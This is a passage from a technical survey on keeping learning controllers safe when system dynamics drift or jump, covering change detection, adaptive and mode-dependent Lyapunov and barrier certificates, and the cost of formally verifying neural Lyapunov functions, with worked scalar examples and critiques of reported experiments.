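where z is the number of standard deviations by which the loss exceeds its average over about the last 100 checks. It raises an alarm when S passes 8. If the loss jumps by three standard deviations, S grows by 2.5 per check and the alarm comes at the fourth. But if the loss rises by only 0.001 standard deviations per check, z averages about 0.055, far below 0.5. Over 5,000 checks the loss would rise by five standard deviations without any systematic growth in S. The moving average prevents false alarms while the model is still learning, but for the same reason it absorbs wear. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

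Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, use a test that can notice gradual change, because it compares each measurement with all the data since the last reset. The program resets the data when the measurement y satisfies

|y − μ| > √ρ·σ + w̄,

where √ρ·σ allows for the model's uncertainty and w̄ for noise. On simulated functions with steady drift, these resets did better than periodic resets, even though the periodic method knew the true rate of change. Gradual forgetting with the true rate served as the best-case reference, but with a wrong rate it did worse than the test-based resets.

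### An abrupt fault

Suppose that a jumps from 1.2 to 1.4. With a sliding window of 100 readings, the old data bias the estimate by more than 0.05 for the next 75 steps. If actions are limited to ±1, the jump also reduces the recoverable distance from 5 to 2.5. A state at 3 was safe before the jump, but now it grows to 17 in ten steps even under the strongest correction. Detecting the jump and adapting the model therefore helps only if the state is still recoverable when the alarm comes.

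Yang doubled gravity or halved motor strength for a simulated walker to test ways of responding to such a jump. The table shows average returns over three runs.

| Change | Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double gravity | Keep all data | 268 | 256 |
| | Restart the dynamics model | 171 | 441 |
| | Discard old data, keep the model | 323 | 459 |
| Half motor strength | Keep all data | 172 | 173 |
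| | Restart the dynamics model | 183 | 440 |
| | Discard old data, keep the model | 278 | 467 |

Discarding the data but keeping the model gave the fastest recovery. In these comparisons, the program was given the time of the change. When the detector had to find the doubled gravity, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames late, with no false alarms before the change, and the walker recovered equally well. At two frames per action, the walker made 100 to 500 decisions with a wrong model, which matters little for average return but can be far too many for safety. The three runs started from the same trained model, so they are weaker evidence than three independent runs.

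Parameter adaptation also works better when jumps are detected. *ARCADE* (2025) updates a probabilistic model online and resets its parameter estimates when it detects a change. On a simulated cart-pole with known shifts, it had lower prediction errors than Gaussian-process and neural-network alternatives, and did markedly worse without detection. Its uncertainty rose right after each shift and fell as the model adapted, as it should in a calibrated model. Context inference can be even faster if the controller already has a model of the fault. With the same measurement noise, a single reading at x = 2 separates a = 1.2 from a = 1.4 by four standard deviations. However, if a jumps to an unknown value such as 1.6, the controller may select the model for 1.4 and certify a distance of 2.5 when the true limit is 1.67.

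Detection also depends on the system's state. With a false-alarm probability of 0.1, the threshold of Brunzema and colleagues after 100 measurements is about five times σ plus five times the noise's standard deviation. At x = 0.2, even a jump in a from 1.2 to 3 shifts the next state by only 0.36, while the noise term alone contributes 0.5 to the threshold. At x = 0, no amount of data reveals a change in a. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) attributes such failures of passive detection to a lack of information rather than a weak statistical test, and argues for deliberate interventions. *DARLING* (2026) forces the controller to probe at regular intervals and analyses the risks of false alarms and late detection. It runs separate detectors for individual state-action pairs, which suits small, finite problems. On a physical machine, each probe would also have to be safe.

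Discarding data after a small change can do more harm than good. When Yang increased gravity by only half, the walker that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, compared with 716 for the one that discarded them. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a threshold from a simple estimation problem. Forgetting reduces the mean squared error only if the change M exceeds

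s·√((1/w − 1/N)/(ρ² − ρ_w²)),

where s is the noise's standard deviation, N and w are the numbers of readings in the full record and the window, and ρ and ρ_w are the stale fractions of each. In the scalar example, suppose half of 400 readings are stale and the last 100 are all fresh. The threshold is then 0.087. After a jump of 0.08, keeping everything gives the slightly smaller error on average. But the full record has a bias of 0.04 that its statistical error of 0.025 does not reveal, whereas the window's error of 0.05 is purely statistical. For a safety proof, the less accurate estimate is therefore preferable because its stated error is correct.

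### A condition that comes back

If a truck alternates between loaded and empty trips, yesterday's data may be useful again today. Yang and colleagues compared replay from the full history, from only the latest 10,000 transitions, and from a diverse sample of past experience. They averaged the returns over five seeds on the simulated walker.

| Change | Full history | Recent data only | Diverse history |
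|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One actuator disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength halved and restored in turn | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Forgetting old data worked better when the loss of motor strength was permanent, but keeping it worked better when the same loss was temporary. When the loss recurred, each condition lasted 20,000 frames, about the length of the recent-data buffer, so at every switch the buffer held almost only data from the condition that had just ended. A detector that deletes old data at every switch would have the same problem, and parameter adaptation would have to re-estimate the same values each time.

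Context inference best suits a system that returns to earlier conditions, because it can store a model for each condition and reuse it. Tomashevskiy notes that an early version, the hidden-mode Markov decision process, needs to be given the number of conditions in advance, while later methods can discover new ones. To use a stored model in a safety proof, the controller would have to account for the chance of selecting the wrong one.

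### When nobody knows the drift rate

The best window depends on the drift rate, which engineers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal give a method that chooses the window from the data. It starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window as long as the estimates from the latest W and 2W observations differ by no more than about four times the statistical error. Otherwise, it stops and keeps W. With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound for any fixed window.

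In the scalar example, ignoring noise in the comparison and the method's smaller correction terms, the program would pass W = 256 and stop at W = 512. The error there is 0.150, twice the minimum, which is a good result for a method that uses no prior information about the drift. But two limits of the guarantee matter for control. It assumes independent observations, while each state of a controlled system depends on the previous one. Its error bound also contains the unknown drift, so the method can choose a good window but cannot calculate how wrong the resulting model may be. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) tightens the statistical part of the bound by calculating it from the data, but still assumes independent samples.

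For reinforcement learning, the constants in such guarantees can be enormous. MASTER, a general method that restarts learning when its tests indicate a change, achieves the best possible order of regret without knowledge of the drift. However, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that these tests cannot detect anything in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, or about 144 days at 100 steps per second. MASTER's regret bound is uninformative until about 4·10¹⁴ steps. In their simulations of a simpler problem with occasional jumps, standard change-detection methods consistently outperformed MASTER.

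The test of Brunzema and colleagues needs no drift rate either, and its false-alarm probability is known. But it examines only the points the program visits, and a lack of alarms does not prove the system is unchanged. Past data also cannot rule out a jump at the next step. The engineer has to assume a limit on the drift to get a bound that a safety proof can use, just as the proof for a fixed system assumes a limit on the size of the unknown function.

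## Certificates and constraints that change with the system

When the dynamics drift, a stability proof needs both a model that tracks the change and a Lyapunov function that is valid for the new dynamics. The old function can become invalid even if the system is still stable.

### How an old certificate fails

Suppose the scalar example has no delay or noise and the policy is u = −1.5·x. With a = 1.2, each step multiplies the deviation by −0.3, and a valid Lyapunov function is V(x) = x for positive states and V(x) = −x/2 for negative ones. If a then drops to 0.8, each step multiplies the deviation by −0.7. The state still converges, but from x = −2 it moves to 1.4, and V rises from 1 to 1.4. V no longer proves stability, although x² would. If a instead rose above 2.5, the state would diverge and no Lyapunov function could exist. A failed test of the old function therefore does not show whether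 the system has become unstable or only needs a new function.

Finding a valid function for each version of the system is not sufficient either, because switching between stable versions can make the system diverge, as it did with varying delays. Consider a system with two state variables and two modes, where g = √2.4 ≈ 1.55:

- Mode A moves (x, y) to (g·y, 0).
- Mode B moves (x, y) to (0, g·x).

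In either mode alone, the state reaches zero within two steps. But if the modes alternate, starting with B from (1, 0), the state goes to (0, 1.55), (2.4, 0), (0, 3.72), (5.76, 0) and so on.

### One function for all possible dynamics

A *common Lyapunov function* decreases under every version of the dynamics that may occur. The usual convergence proof then holds however often the system changes, even if the controller does not detect the changes. In the scalar example with u = −1.2·x, x² is a common Lyapunov function for all a between 0.25 and 2.15. Modes A and B have no common Lyapunov function, since one would prove that the alternating system converges, which it does not.

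The main disadvantage of a common function is its small certified region. Suppose actions must lie between −1 and 1, and a can take any value between 1.1 and 1.5. The worst value, 1.5, again sets the limit, so a common function certifies only distances below 2, although the controller could recover from any distance below 10 if a stayed at 1.1.

### A function that depends on time or a measured parameter

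A Lyapunov function V(x, t) can change with the system. It must satisfy V(x(t+1), t+1) < V(x(t), t), but this condition alone does not prove stability. For example, if the system without control is x(t+1) = a·x(t) with a = 1.2, x² grows by 44% per step, yet V = 0.5ᵗ·x² falls by 28%. The proof therefore also requires V to stay between two fixed functions of x that are zero only at the target, and to fall at each step by an amount that, for a given x, does not shrink toward zero over time.

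Such a function is useful if the engineer knows the future changes, as with a rocket that burns fuel on a schedule. More often, the controller can only measure the parameter θ that is changing, such as a truck's load. A *parameter-dependent Lyapunov function* V(x, θ) must satisfy

V(x(t+1), θ′) < V(x(t), θ)

for every value θ′ that can follow θ in one step. This condition requires a limit on how fast θ can change.

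In the scalar example with limited actions, suppose the controller measures a, which changes by at most r per step. A natural choice is V(x, a) = (a − 1)·|x|, which equals 1 exactly at the limit of recovery. Let v be its present value. When the action is at its limit, the next deviation has size |x| − (1 − v), so the next value of V is at most (a − 1 + r)·(|x| − 1 + v). This is less than v if

v < 1 / (1 + r/((a − 1)·(a − 1 + r))).

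For a between 1.1 and 1.5, the limit on v is tightest at a = 1.1, where v must be below 0.91 for r = 0.001 and below 0.52 for r = 0.01. Dividing these limits by a − 1 gives the certified distances.

| Present value of a | Common function | Parameter-dependent, r = 0.001 | Parameter-dependent, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.00 | 9.10 | 5.24 |
| 1.2 | 2.00 | 4.55 | 2.62 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.05 |

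Slower drift allows a larger region. At a = 1.5 the common function does better. The same policy works for both certificates, so the engineer can use whichever one covers the current state. If the controller estimates a instead of measuring it, V must also account for the estimation error.

### One function per mode and a minimum time between switches

If the system jumps among a few modes, the engineer can find a separate function V_i for each mode i. Suppose V_i shrinks to at most ρ times its value at each step in its own mode. At a switch to mode j, the state stays the same but the function changes, and V_j may be larger than V_i by a factor of up to μ. After n steps in one mode and a switch, the new function is therefore at most μ·ρⁿ times the value at the start of the old mode. The values at successive switches tend to zero if μ·ρⁿ < 1, which means

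n > ln μ / ln(1/ρ).

This minimum stay in each mode is the *dwell time*. If each step multiplies V by 0.8 and a switch can triple it, the dwell time must be at least five steps, because 3·0.8⁵ ≈ 0.98 is below 1 while 3·0.8⁴ ≈ 1.23 is not.

Modes A and B fit these numbers exactly with V_A = x² + 3y² and V_B = 3x² + y². Under mode A, the next value of V_A is 2.4·y², which is at most 0.8 times the current value, and each function is at most three times the other. The formula therefore requires five steps per mode, although the true minimum is two. Replacing both 3s with 6s gives ρ = 0.4 and μ = 6, and the formula then requires only two steps because 6·0.4² = 0.96 < 1. A long dwell time can therefore result from a poor choice of functions rather than from the system itself.

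Occasional faster switches are acceptable if the *average* time between switches is long enough, but V may then grow for a while before it shrinks. That growth matters if the state must also stay inside a level set V ≤ c. If a switch that triples V could happen immediately, only starting states with V ≤ c/3 are safe. The calculation also assumes that the controller changes its policy at the moment of the switch. If it detects the switch late, V may rise in the meantime, and the modes must last longer to compensate.

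### Proving that safety returns after a change

All these certificates require the engineer to know the possible dynamics in advance. *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) covers the case where an unexpected change may push the system out of its safe set, and gives conditions under which the system provably returns to it.

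The proof uses a property of barrier functions outside the safe set. If h is negative, the usual barrier condition makes the violation shrink by at least a fraction η at each step. The controller does not know the new dynamics, so it enforces the condition on the predicted next state with an added margin ε:

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x) + ε.

The model predicts the change in the state as a weighted sum of known functions. After each step, the learner moves the weights closer to every weight vector that fits the newest measurement. In the noise-free scalar example, this replaces the estimate â with â + λ·(a − â), where λ is between 0 and 2. If a jumps from 1.2 to 1.4 and λ = 0.6, the error falls from 0.2 to 0.08 after one update and to 0.032 after two. But with the noisy readings from the earlier drift example, whose standard deviation was 0.5, each update would also add noise with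 a standard deviation of about 0.3. The theory avoids this problem by assuming deterministic dynamics.

The theorem has seven premises. The model has finitely many weights, its functions are bounded, and h has a known Lipschitz constant L_h. The other four are more demanding:

- At every step, some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition with its margin under the current model.
- Whenever the current weights fit the newest measurement, the prediction error was at most ε/L_h.
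- Otherwise, the update reduces the squared distance to every fitting weight vector by at least some fixed amount q.
- At least one weight vector fits all the measurements.

Under these premises, if the weights start at a distance D from a vector that fits every measurement, at most D²/q measurements can contradict the model. At all other steps, the margin covers the prediction error, so the true system satisfies the barrier condition and any violation shrinks. Ohnishi and colleagues express the result as Lyapunov stability of an augmented state, which here consists of the physical state and the model's weights. To prove convergence to both the safe states and correct weights, they also assume that new measurements keep contradicting the model until the state and weights have both converged.

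The last premise rules out continuing drift, because no single weight vector fits data from a system that keeps changing. After one abrupt change, we can restart the argument with the new data. Ohnishi and colleagues leave ongoing change and multiple modes to future work. The theorem also doesn't limit how far the state leaves the safe set before it returns, so the theorem is useful for a robot that can briefly leave its work area, but not for a truck that must not hit the vehicle ahead.

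The recovery test used a simulated quadrotor that had to keep its vertical position between −3 and 3. After 20 seconds of random actions, the effect of each motor command became five times as strong. The adaptive model brought the quadrotor back to the safe set and found the new dynamics. A Gaussian-process model approached them only slowly, as one would expect from a model that keeps its old data.

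In another test, the downward acceleration increased and the motors lost a tenth of their strength. The adaptive learner reached an average value of 64.7, compared with 65.8 for a Gaussian-process learner. With standard deviations of about 40, this difference does not show that either is better. The adaptive learner was able to continue after the change without resetting its value function.

### Learning a policy for a range of parameters

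Some systems change in a way that the controller can measure. Bao and Mohammadpour Velni (2022), in *Safe control of nonlinear systems in LPV framework using model-based reinforcement learning*, use a *linear parameter-varying* model,

x(k+1) = A(θ(k))·x(k) + B(θ(k))·u(k).

The controller measures the current values of the parameters θ, but their future values are unknown. A Bayesian neural network, which has probability distributions instead of fixed weights, learns how A depends on θ. Each random draw of the weights gives one plausible model. A reinforcement-learning program then trains the policy in simulation. At each step, the program draws several models, predicts the next state with each, and ends the episode if any prediction violates the constraints.

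The theorem requires the true trajectory to lie within the range of the simulated ones with probability at least 1 − δ. The real system is then safe and stable with that probability if the policy keeps every simulated trajectory within the constraints, brings it close to the target and keeps it there, for a set of parameter histories that includes the real one. The result depends on simulating enough models and parameter histories for long enough, and there is no function V(x, θ) that an engineer could test state by state.

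The training procedure does not establish these conditions. In their main example, Bao and Mohammadpour Velni drew ten models per step. If the true next state were one more independent draw from the same distribution, it would have only a 9/11 chance, or about 82%, of falling between the smallest and largest of the ten predictions. The program also continues each episode from the average of the predicted states, which understates how much model errors accumulate. For example, suppose a in the scalar example is either 1.1 or 1.3 and the controller applies no input. After five steps from x = 1, the averaged simulation predicts at most 1.3·1.2⁴ ≈ 2.70, but a system with a = 1.3 reaches 3.71.

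The example system had two state variables and three changing parameters. A model-free learner trained directly on it violated the constraints 62 times in 1,000 steps. The model-based policy satisfied the constraints when it trained on the true parameter history. When it trained on random parameter values, it could not stabilize the system under fast changes. Limiting the simulated changes to a known maximum rate improved control considerably. A policy trained on fast changes also did well under slow ones, but one trained on slow changes did not do well under fast ones. Bao and Mohammadpour Velni therefore recommend training with faster changes than the real system is likely to have.

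Another test of the method used a simulated control moment gyroscope, a spinning wheel mounted in movable frames called gimbals. The policy had to bring two gimbal angles to zero using two motors. After 2,800 training episodes, it tracked the target very precisely. However, one of the two changing parameters was an angle that the policy controlled. The test therefore shows that the model can represent nonlinear dynamics, but gives little evidence about how the method handles wear or other outside changes.

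### Adapting the Lyapunov function itself

If an unmeasured change makes the old certificate invalid, training a new one may take too much time and data. In *Meta-Learning-Based Adaptive Stability Certificates for Dynamical Systems*, Jena, Kalathil and Xie (2023) train a neural network that can become a Lyapunov function for a changed system after a few updates.

Before deployment, the program samples many versions of the system around its normal parameters. It repeats three steps:

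1. For each sampled version, it makes a copy of the network and adjusts it slightly to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions.
2. It measures the remaining violations on other data from the same version.
3. It changes the original network so that the adjusted copies do better.

The original network only has to be a good starting point for adaptation, and need not be a valid Lyapunov function for any system. After the real system changes, the program might adapt the network with ten updates, using 50 measurements of the state and its rate of change. The method does not change the controller, so it cannot restore stability if the controller no longer stabilizes the system.

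A grid test with Lipschitz margins then checks the adapted function, as in the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues. The test needs the rate of change at every grid point. 50 measurements do not provide this, so the program still needs a model of the changed system. The test also fails close to the target, as it does in the earlier method, so that neighbourhood needs a separate proof.

The table compares the certified region of the meta-learned function with those of three alternatives on four simulated systems. One alternative was a network trained on the normal system and adjusted with the same small data set. The other two, a quadratic function and a sum-of-squares polynomial, were computed with full access to the changed system.

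| Changed system | Quadratic function | Sum-of-squares polynomial | Adjusted ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, longer rod | similar | similar | none found |
| Three microgrids | smaller | smaller | none found |
| Five microgrids | smaller | none found | none found |
| Ducted fan | smaller | none found | smaller |

A network trained entirely on the changed system certified the largest region in every case, but it needed much more data and time. This is good evidence that the preparation helps. However, each certificate applies to one fixed set of new parameters, and no certificate is valid while the program collects data and adapts the function. If the system kept switching, the engineer would also have to compare successive functions and check the dwell time.

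### Statistical guarantees under smooth change

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak et al., 2020) uses a weaker definition of safety, under which a new policy is safe if its future expected return is at least as high as that of a trusted existing policy. The algorithm first estimates how the new policy would have performed in each past episode, giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would have chosen more often. It then fits a trend to these estimates, forecasts performance in the next episodes, and adopts the new policy only if the forecast is better than the trusted policy's with high confidence.

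This method does not need a model of the dynamics, and it can use a steady trend in performance. For example, if a new policy's estimated return has risen from 5 to 9 over recent episodes while the trusted policy's has stayed at 8, the trend favours the new policy even though its average is lower. The guarantee requires performance to change smoothly enough for the fitted trend to continue, so an abrupt fault can invalidate it. Unlike a Lyapunov certificate, the guarantee applies to average return and not to the states that the system visits.

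Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, study a constrained Markov decision process where the constraints apply in expectation and the dynamics, rewards and constraints may all change. Their algorithm penalizes constraint violations, adjusts the penalty as it learns, and restarts periodically to discard outdated information. Given known limits on the total change, called variation budgets, they bound both the lost return and the total constraint violation over all episodes. If the total change is small enough, the average violation per episode tends to zero. These bounds do not show that any particular episode is safe, or that the state returns to a target after a disturbance.

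### Constraints that adapt to the situation

Sometimes the dynamics stay fixed but the permitted states change, as when an obstacle crosses a robot's path. The barrier function then depends on time, and the controller must compare the next state with the next constraint:

h(x(t+1), t+1) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x(t), t).

This requires some warning, because a sudden change in the limit can leave the controller without any action that satisfies it.

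*Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a policy several steps ahead against the constraint that applies at each step. The policy includes terms that push the state and action away from their limits. The paper proves stability for a fixed model, provided that the target eventually stays within the constraints. The proofs do not cover systems whose dynamics also change.

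*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, a program that adjusts its constraints to changing traffic. The *context* consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. LILAC+ predicts the next contexts and combines three kinds of constraint. The first adjusts the required gaps and closing speeds to the context, the second makes the program more cautious when the context may change faster than the learner can adapt, and the third divides the remaining safety budget over the remaining steps. With a budget of 5 and 100 steps left, for instance, the basic limit is a cost of 0.05 per step, which the program lowers if it predicts more risk. A shield replaces any action that violates a constraint.

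In the main experiment, a simulated car had to merge onto a motorway while the traffic conditions changed. The table shows averages over 30 runs from ten random seeds.

| Method | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Most of the reduction in violations came from having constraints at all. Fixed constraints prevented 97% of the violations but reduced the reward by 33%. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by a further 8%.

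LILAC+ averages 1.55 violations, with a reported standard deviation of 0.01 across runs. Whole-number counts with that average must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5, so each run's figure is presumably an average over several episodes. The context detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test whether the program can recognize them from sensor data.

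The safety argument for LILAC+ assumes that the context estimates and predictions are accurate, the constraints are correct for each context, the division of the safety budget is valid, a permitted or fallback action is always available, and the context changes only by a limited amount. Under these assumptions, Tomashevskiy shows that every action satisfies the current constraints. A Lyapunov or barrier certificate would also have to show that these actions keep the system in states where safe actions remain available, which LILAC+ assumes rather than proves.

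### Adjustment speed as a constraint

The dwell-time condition compares how fast a system recovers with how often it changes. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) makes a similar comparison with learned estimates. One neural network summarizes recent transitions as a context vector, and another predicts this vector ten updates ahead. The predicted change, A, is the distance between the current and predicted vectors. The program compares A with a capacity C, calculated from past changes after which the violation rate stayed below a chosen level.

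If A exceeds C, the program penalizes risky actions during training and lowers the risk that its shield permits. With ρ = A/C, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the permitted risk is

τ₀ − λ·max(0, ρ − 1),

where τ₀ is the normal limit and λ sets how strongly the program reacts.

C is calculated from a high quantile of the changes from which the learner recovered, ignoring the failures. Suppose the learner recovers from half of all changes at every size from 1 to 10. C may then be 9, although the learner fails to recover from half of the changes of size 1. An A below C therefore does not show that recovery is likely. By contrast, a dwell time comes from a proven rate of decrease that applies to every state in the certified region.

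Tomashevskiy tested the method on the same merging task with ten random seeds. The traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step. All versions trained for 20,000 steps. The table gives the share of steps with a violation. "Early" covers the 1,000 steps after each change, and "late" covers steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change. "Peak" is the worst 1,000-step period.

| Version | Early | Peak | Late |
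|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 0.0690 | 0.0840 | 0.0698 |
| Training penalty only | 0.0560 | 0.0415 | 0.0598 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 | 0.0335 | 0.0308 |
| Both | 0.0440 | 0.0535 | 0.0402 |

The combined version reduced early violations by 36%, but the car still violated the safety rule in 44 of every 1,000 steps. For both partial versions, the reported early violation rate is higher than the rate in the worst 1,000-step period, which is impossible because the early rate is defined as an average over such periods. These figures are therefore weak evidence about whether the penalty or the shield works better.

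The experiment also provides little evidence about recovery from a single change, because each step has a 50% chance of a change and each "early" period therefore contains about 500 of them. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that further changes may occur within these periods. A car could also have a low violation rate because it brakes too often. The paper does not report reward or how often the shield intervened, so the effect of the safety improvement on performance is unknown.

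The theoretical guarantee covers only the estimated risk of the next step. If the program ranks the actions' risks correctly, up to a bounded error, replacing a forbidden action with the lowest-risk permitted one does not increase the predicted risk. The risk can still rise at every later step. A Lyapunov certificate would have to show that some function of the state falls along the whole trajectory, including through each change of traffic conditions.

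## What it costs to check a learned certificate

A neural network trained as a Lyapunov function is only a candidate until someone checks it. The weakest evidence is a low *training loss*, which shows that the decrease condition holds, or nearly holds, at the training states. A *test on sampled states* checks more states, but not the ones between the samples. A *finite-sample guarantee* is a conclusion from the samples that holds with a stated probability, under assumptions about how the states were sampled. A *formal proof* covers every state in a region if the dynamics model is right.

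A candidate can pass the test at every sampled state and still fail between them. In the scalar example without delay or noise, let the policy be u = −0.7·x·cos(20π·x), and test V(x) = x² at every multiple of 0.1 from −5 to 5. The cosine is 1 at these states, so the next state is 0.5·x and V falls at every sample except the target. Halfway between neighboring samples, the cosine is −1, so the next state is 1.9·x and V rises. Starting from x = 2.1, the state falls to 1.05, which is halfway between two samples, and then rises to 1.995.

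Random samples would expose this fault quickly, because 59% of all states lead to a rise in V, but they can easily miss a smaller fault. If N independent random states all pass, the faulty part makes up at most ln(1/δ)/N of the region, measured by the sampling distribution, with confidence 1 − δ.

*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) tests a ten-dimensional candidate on about a million random states. Half of them lie in the candidate's level set, and V decreases at all of these. By the formula, the faulty share is below nine millionths with 99% confidence. But in ten dimensions, a cube with sides 31% as long as the domain's fills only eight millionths of the domain's volume. The comparison is rough because the samples were denser near the target, but it shows how large a faulty region such a test can miss. The paper describes the result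 as numerical evidence, not a verified certificate.

### Splitting boxes where the proof is difficult

The grid test of Berkenkamp and colleagues uses a Lipschitz margin to cover the states between grid points, but its spacing is the same everywhere. *Branch-and-bound* starts with one large box of states and calculates a lower bound on the decrease of V across it. If the bound is positive, the box is verified. Otherwise, the program splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

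For example, with u = −0.7·x and V = x², V falls by 0.75·x² per step. On the interval from 1 to 2, the fall at the midpoint is 1.69. For states up to 5, the fall changes by at most 7.5 per unit of distance, so the Lipschitz bound is 1.69 − 7.5·0.5 = −2.06, which proves nothing. The program needs two splits, and checks five intervals in all, before every piece passes. A sharper bound also uses the slope at the midpoint, 2.25, and the curvature, 1.5:

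1.69 − 2.25·0.5 − ½·1.5·0.5² ≈ 0.375.

This proves the decrease on the whole interval at once.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train networks whose slope and curvature have known limits, so that the program can use these sharper bounds. They prove that the number of boxes is at most of the order of

(√n·K·r/(2δ))ⁿ·(volume of the domain),

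where n is the number of dimensions, K the Lipschitz constant of the checked expression, δ the tolerance, and r the larger of 2 and the ratio of the domain's longest side to its shortest. For a cube with sides of 2, K = 1 and δ = 0.1, this gives 800 boxes in two dimensions and about 10¹² in seven. Most boxes usually pass long before this limit. The program may also report success once its upper and lower bounds differ by at most δ. This proves only that any violation is no larger than δ, so the engineer has to build a larger margin into the condition.

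### Training on counterexamples

Another approach is to search directly for a state where V does not fall. A solver such as dReal either proves that the region contains no such state or returns a suspect. In *counterexample-guided training*, the program uses these suspects to improve the candidate:

1. It trains the policy and the Lyapunov function on a set of states.
2. The solver searches the whole region for a violation.
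3. If the solver finds one, the program adds that state, often with others near it, to the training set and returns to step 1.
4. If the solver proves that there are none, the candidate becomes a certificate.

With the cosine policy, the solver might return x = 2.05. Retraining would correct the policy at that point but could create a new fault elsewhere, and in general nothing guarantees that the loop ends.

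More counterexamples per search may help. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, z) for its input z. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided pieces and is linear on each, so the program can prove that V is positive by checking only the corners of the pieces. To test whether V decreases, it searches each piece for the state where V rises fastest. It returns a counterexample from every piece where it finds a fault, and for one two-dimensional candidate it found 20 in 1.8 seconds. The paper leaves retraining on these counterexamples to future work.

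### Carrying bounds through a network

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains α,β-CROWN, a verifier that handles deeper networks. It treats V(x) − V(f(x, u)), with u chosen by the policy, as a chain of simple operations. On a given box of states, it bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions. For example, a ReLU whose input z is between −1 and 1 lies between 0 and 0.5z + 0.5. The verifier then works backwards from the result to the state, combining these bounds into one linear lower bound on the decrease in V. This bound is easy to minimize over the box because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner.

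Linear bounds preserve how quantities depend on each other. Suppose V(x) = |x|, the next state is 0.5·x, and x lies between 1 and 2. The current V is then at least 1 and the next V is at most 1, so bounding them separately proves only that V does not rise. A linear bound expresses both values in terms of the same x, which gives a decrease of 0.5·x, or at least 0.5.

The verifier usually works in three stages. It first follows gradients from many starting states to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole box. If these are inconclusive, it splits the box into smaller ones, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if it reaches the time limit, no answer.

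Level sets are rarely boxes, so Li and colleagues rewrite the stability condition to cover every state in a surrounding box. At each state, either V(x) must be at least ρ, or V must fall by a fixed fraction and the next state must be in the box. If this holds, every trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ converges to the target.

As in the grid test, the neighbourhood of the target needs separate treatment. For continuous time, Li and colleagues check only the shell between two level sets, which proves that trajectories reach the inner set but not that they converge to the target. To prove convergence as well, *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* multiplies a function already known to work near the target by a learned positive factor that equals 1 at the target. A solver confirms that the known function decreases. An error bound,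 evaluated in exact or safely rounded arithmetic, then shows that the product also decreases in a small ball around the target. The solver checks the rest of the level set.

### How large the verified systems are

The table lists results from 2026. None of these systems has a delay or uncertain dynamics.

| System | State variables | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-machine power system | 2 | dReal, 48 parallel jobs | 1,045 s | proof |
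| | 2 | α,β-CROWN | 20 s | proof |
| System with cubic dynamics | 2 | dReal | 346 s | proof |
| | 2 | α,β-CROWN | 53 s | proof |
| Coupled oscillators, 80 hidden units | 4 | α,β-CROWN | over 2 hours | no answer |
| | 4 | Hyperlyve | 1,519 s | no fault found |
| Ten separate cubic equations | 10 | α,β-CROWN | 740 s | proof outside a small hole at the target |
| | 10 | Hyperlyve | 115 s | no fault found |

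The ten-dimensional result comes from an easy problem. Each state variable follows dx/dt = −x³ regardless of the others, and there is no controller. The network has the same size and number of linear pieces as |x₁| + … + |x₁₀|, a function that an engineer could verify in one line because every term shrinks over time. Coupled systems are much harder. For another four-dimensional candidate, α,β-CROWN examined 136 million boxes in the last part of the problem without finishing it, while Hyperlyve found three counterexamples in 390 seconds.

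Wayment and colleagues describe their method as sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid candidate. However, their search for the fastest rise in V is guaranteed to succeed only as the number of sampled points tends to infinity. With finitely many points, it can miss a violation, so Hyperlyve's speed advantage comes partly from a weaker check. They plan to replace this search with a formal method.

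Even on the separate cubic equations, α,β-CROWN's time grew from 130 seconds in eight dimensions to 313 in nine and 740 in ten, a factor of about 2.4 per dimension. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an improvement to α,β-CROWN that reduces its running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. At a factor of 2.4, halving the time offsets the increase from less than one extra dimension.

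### What delay adds

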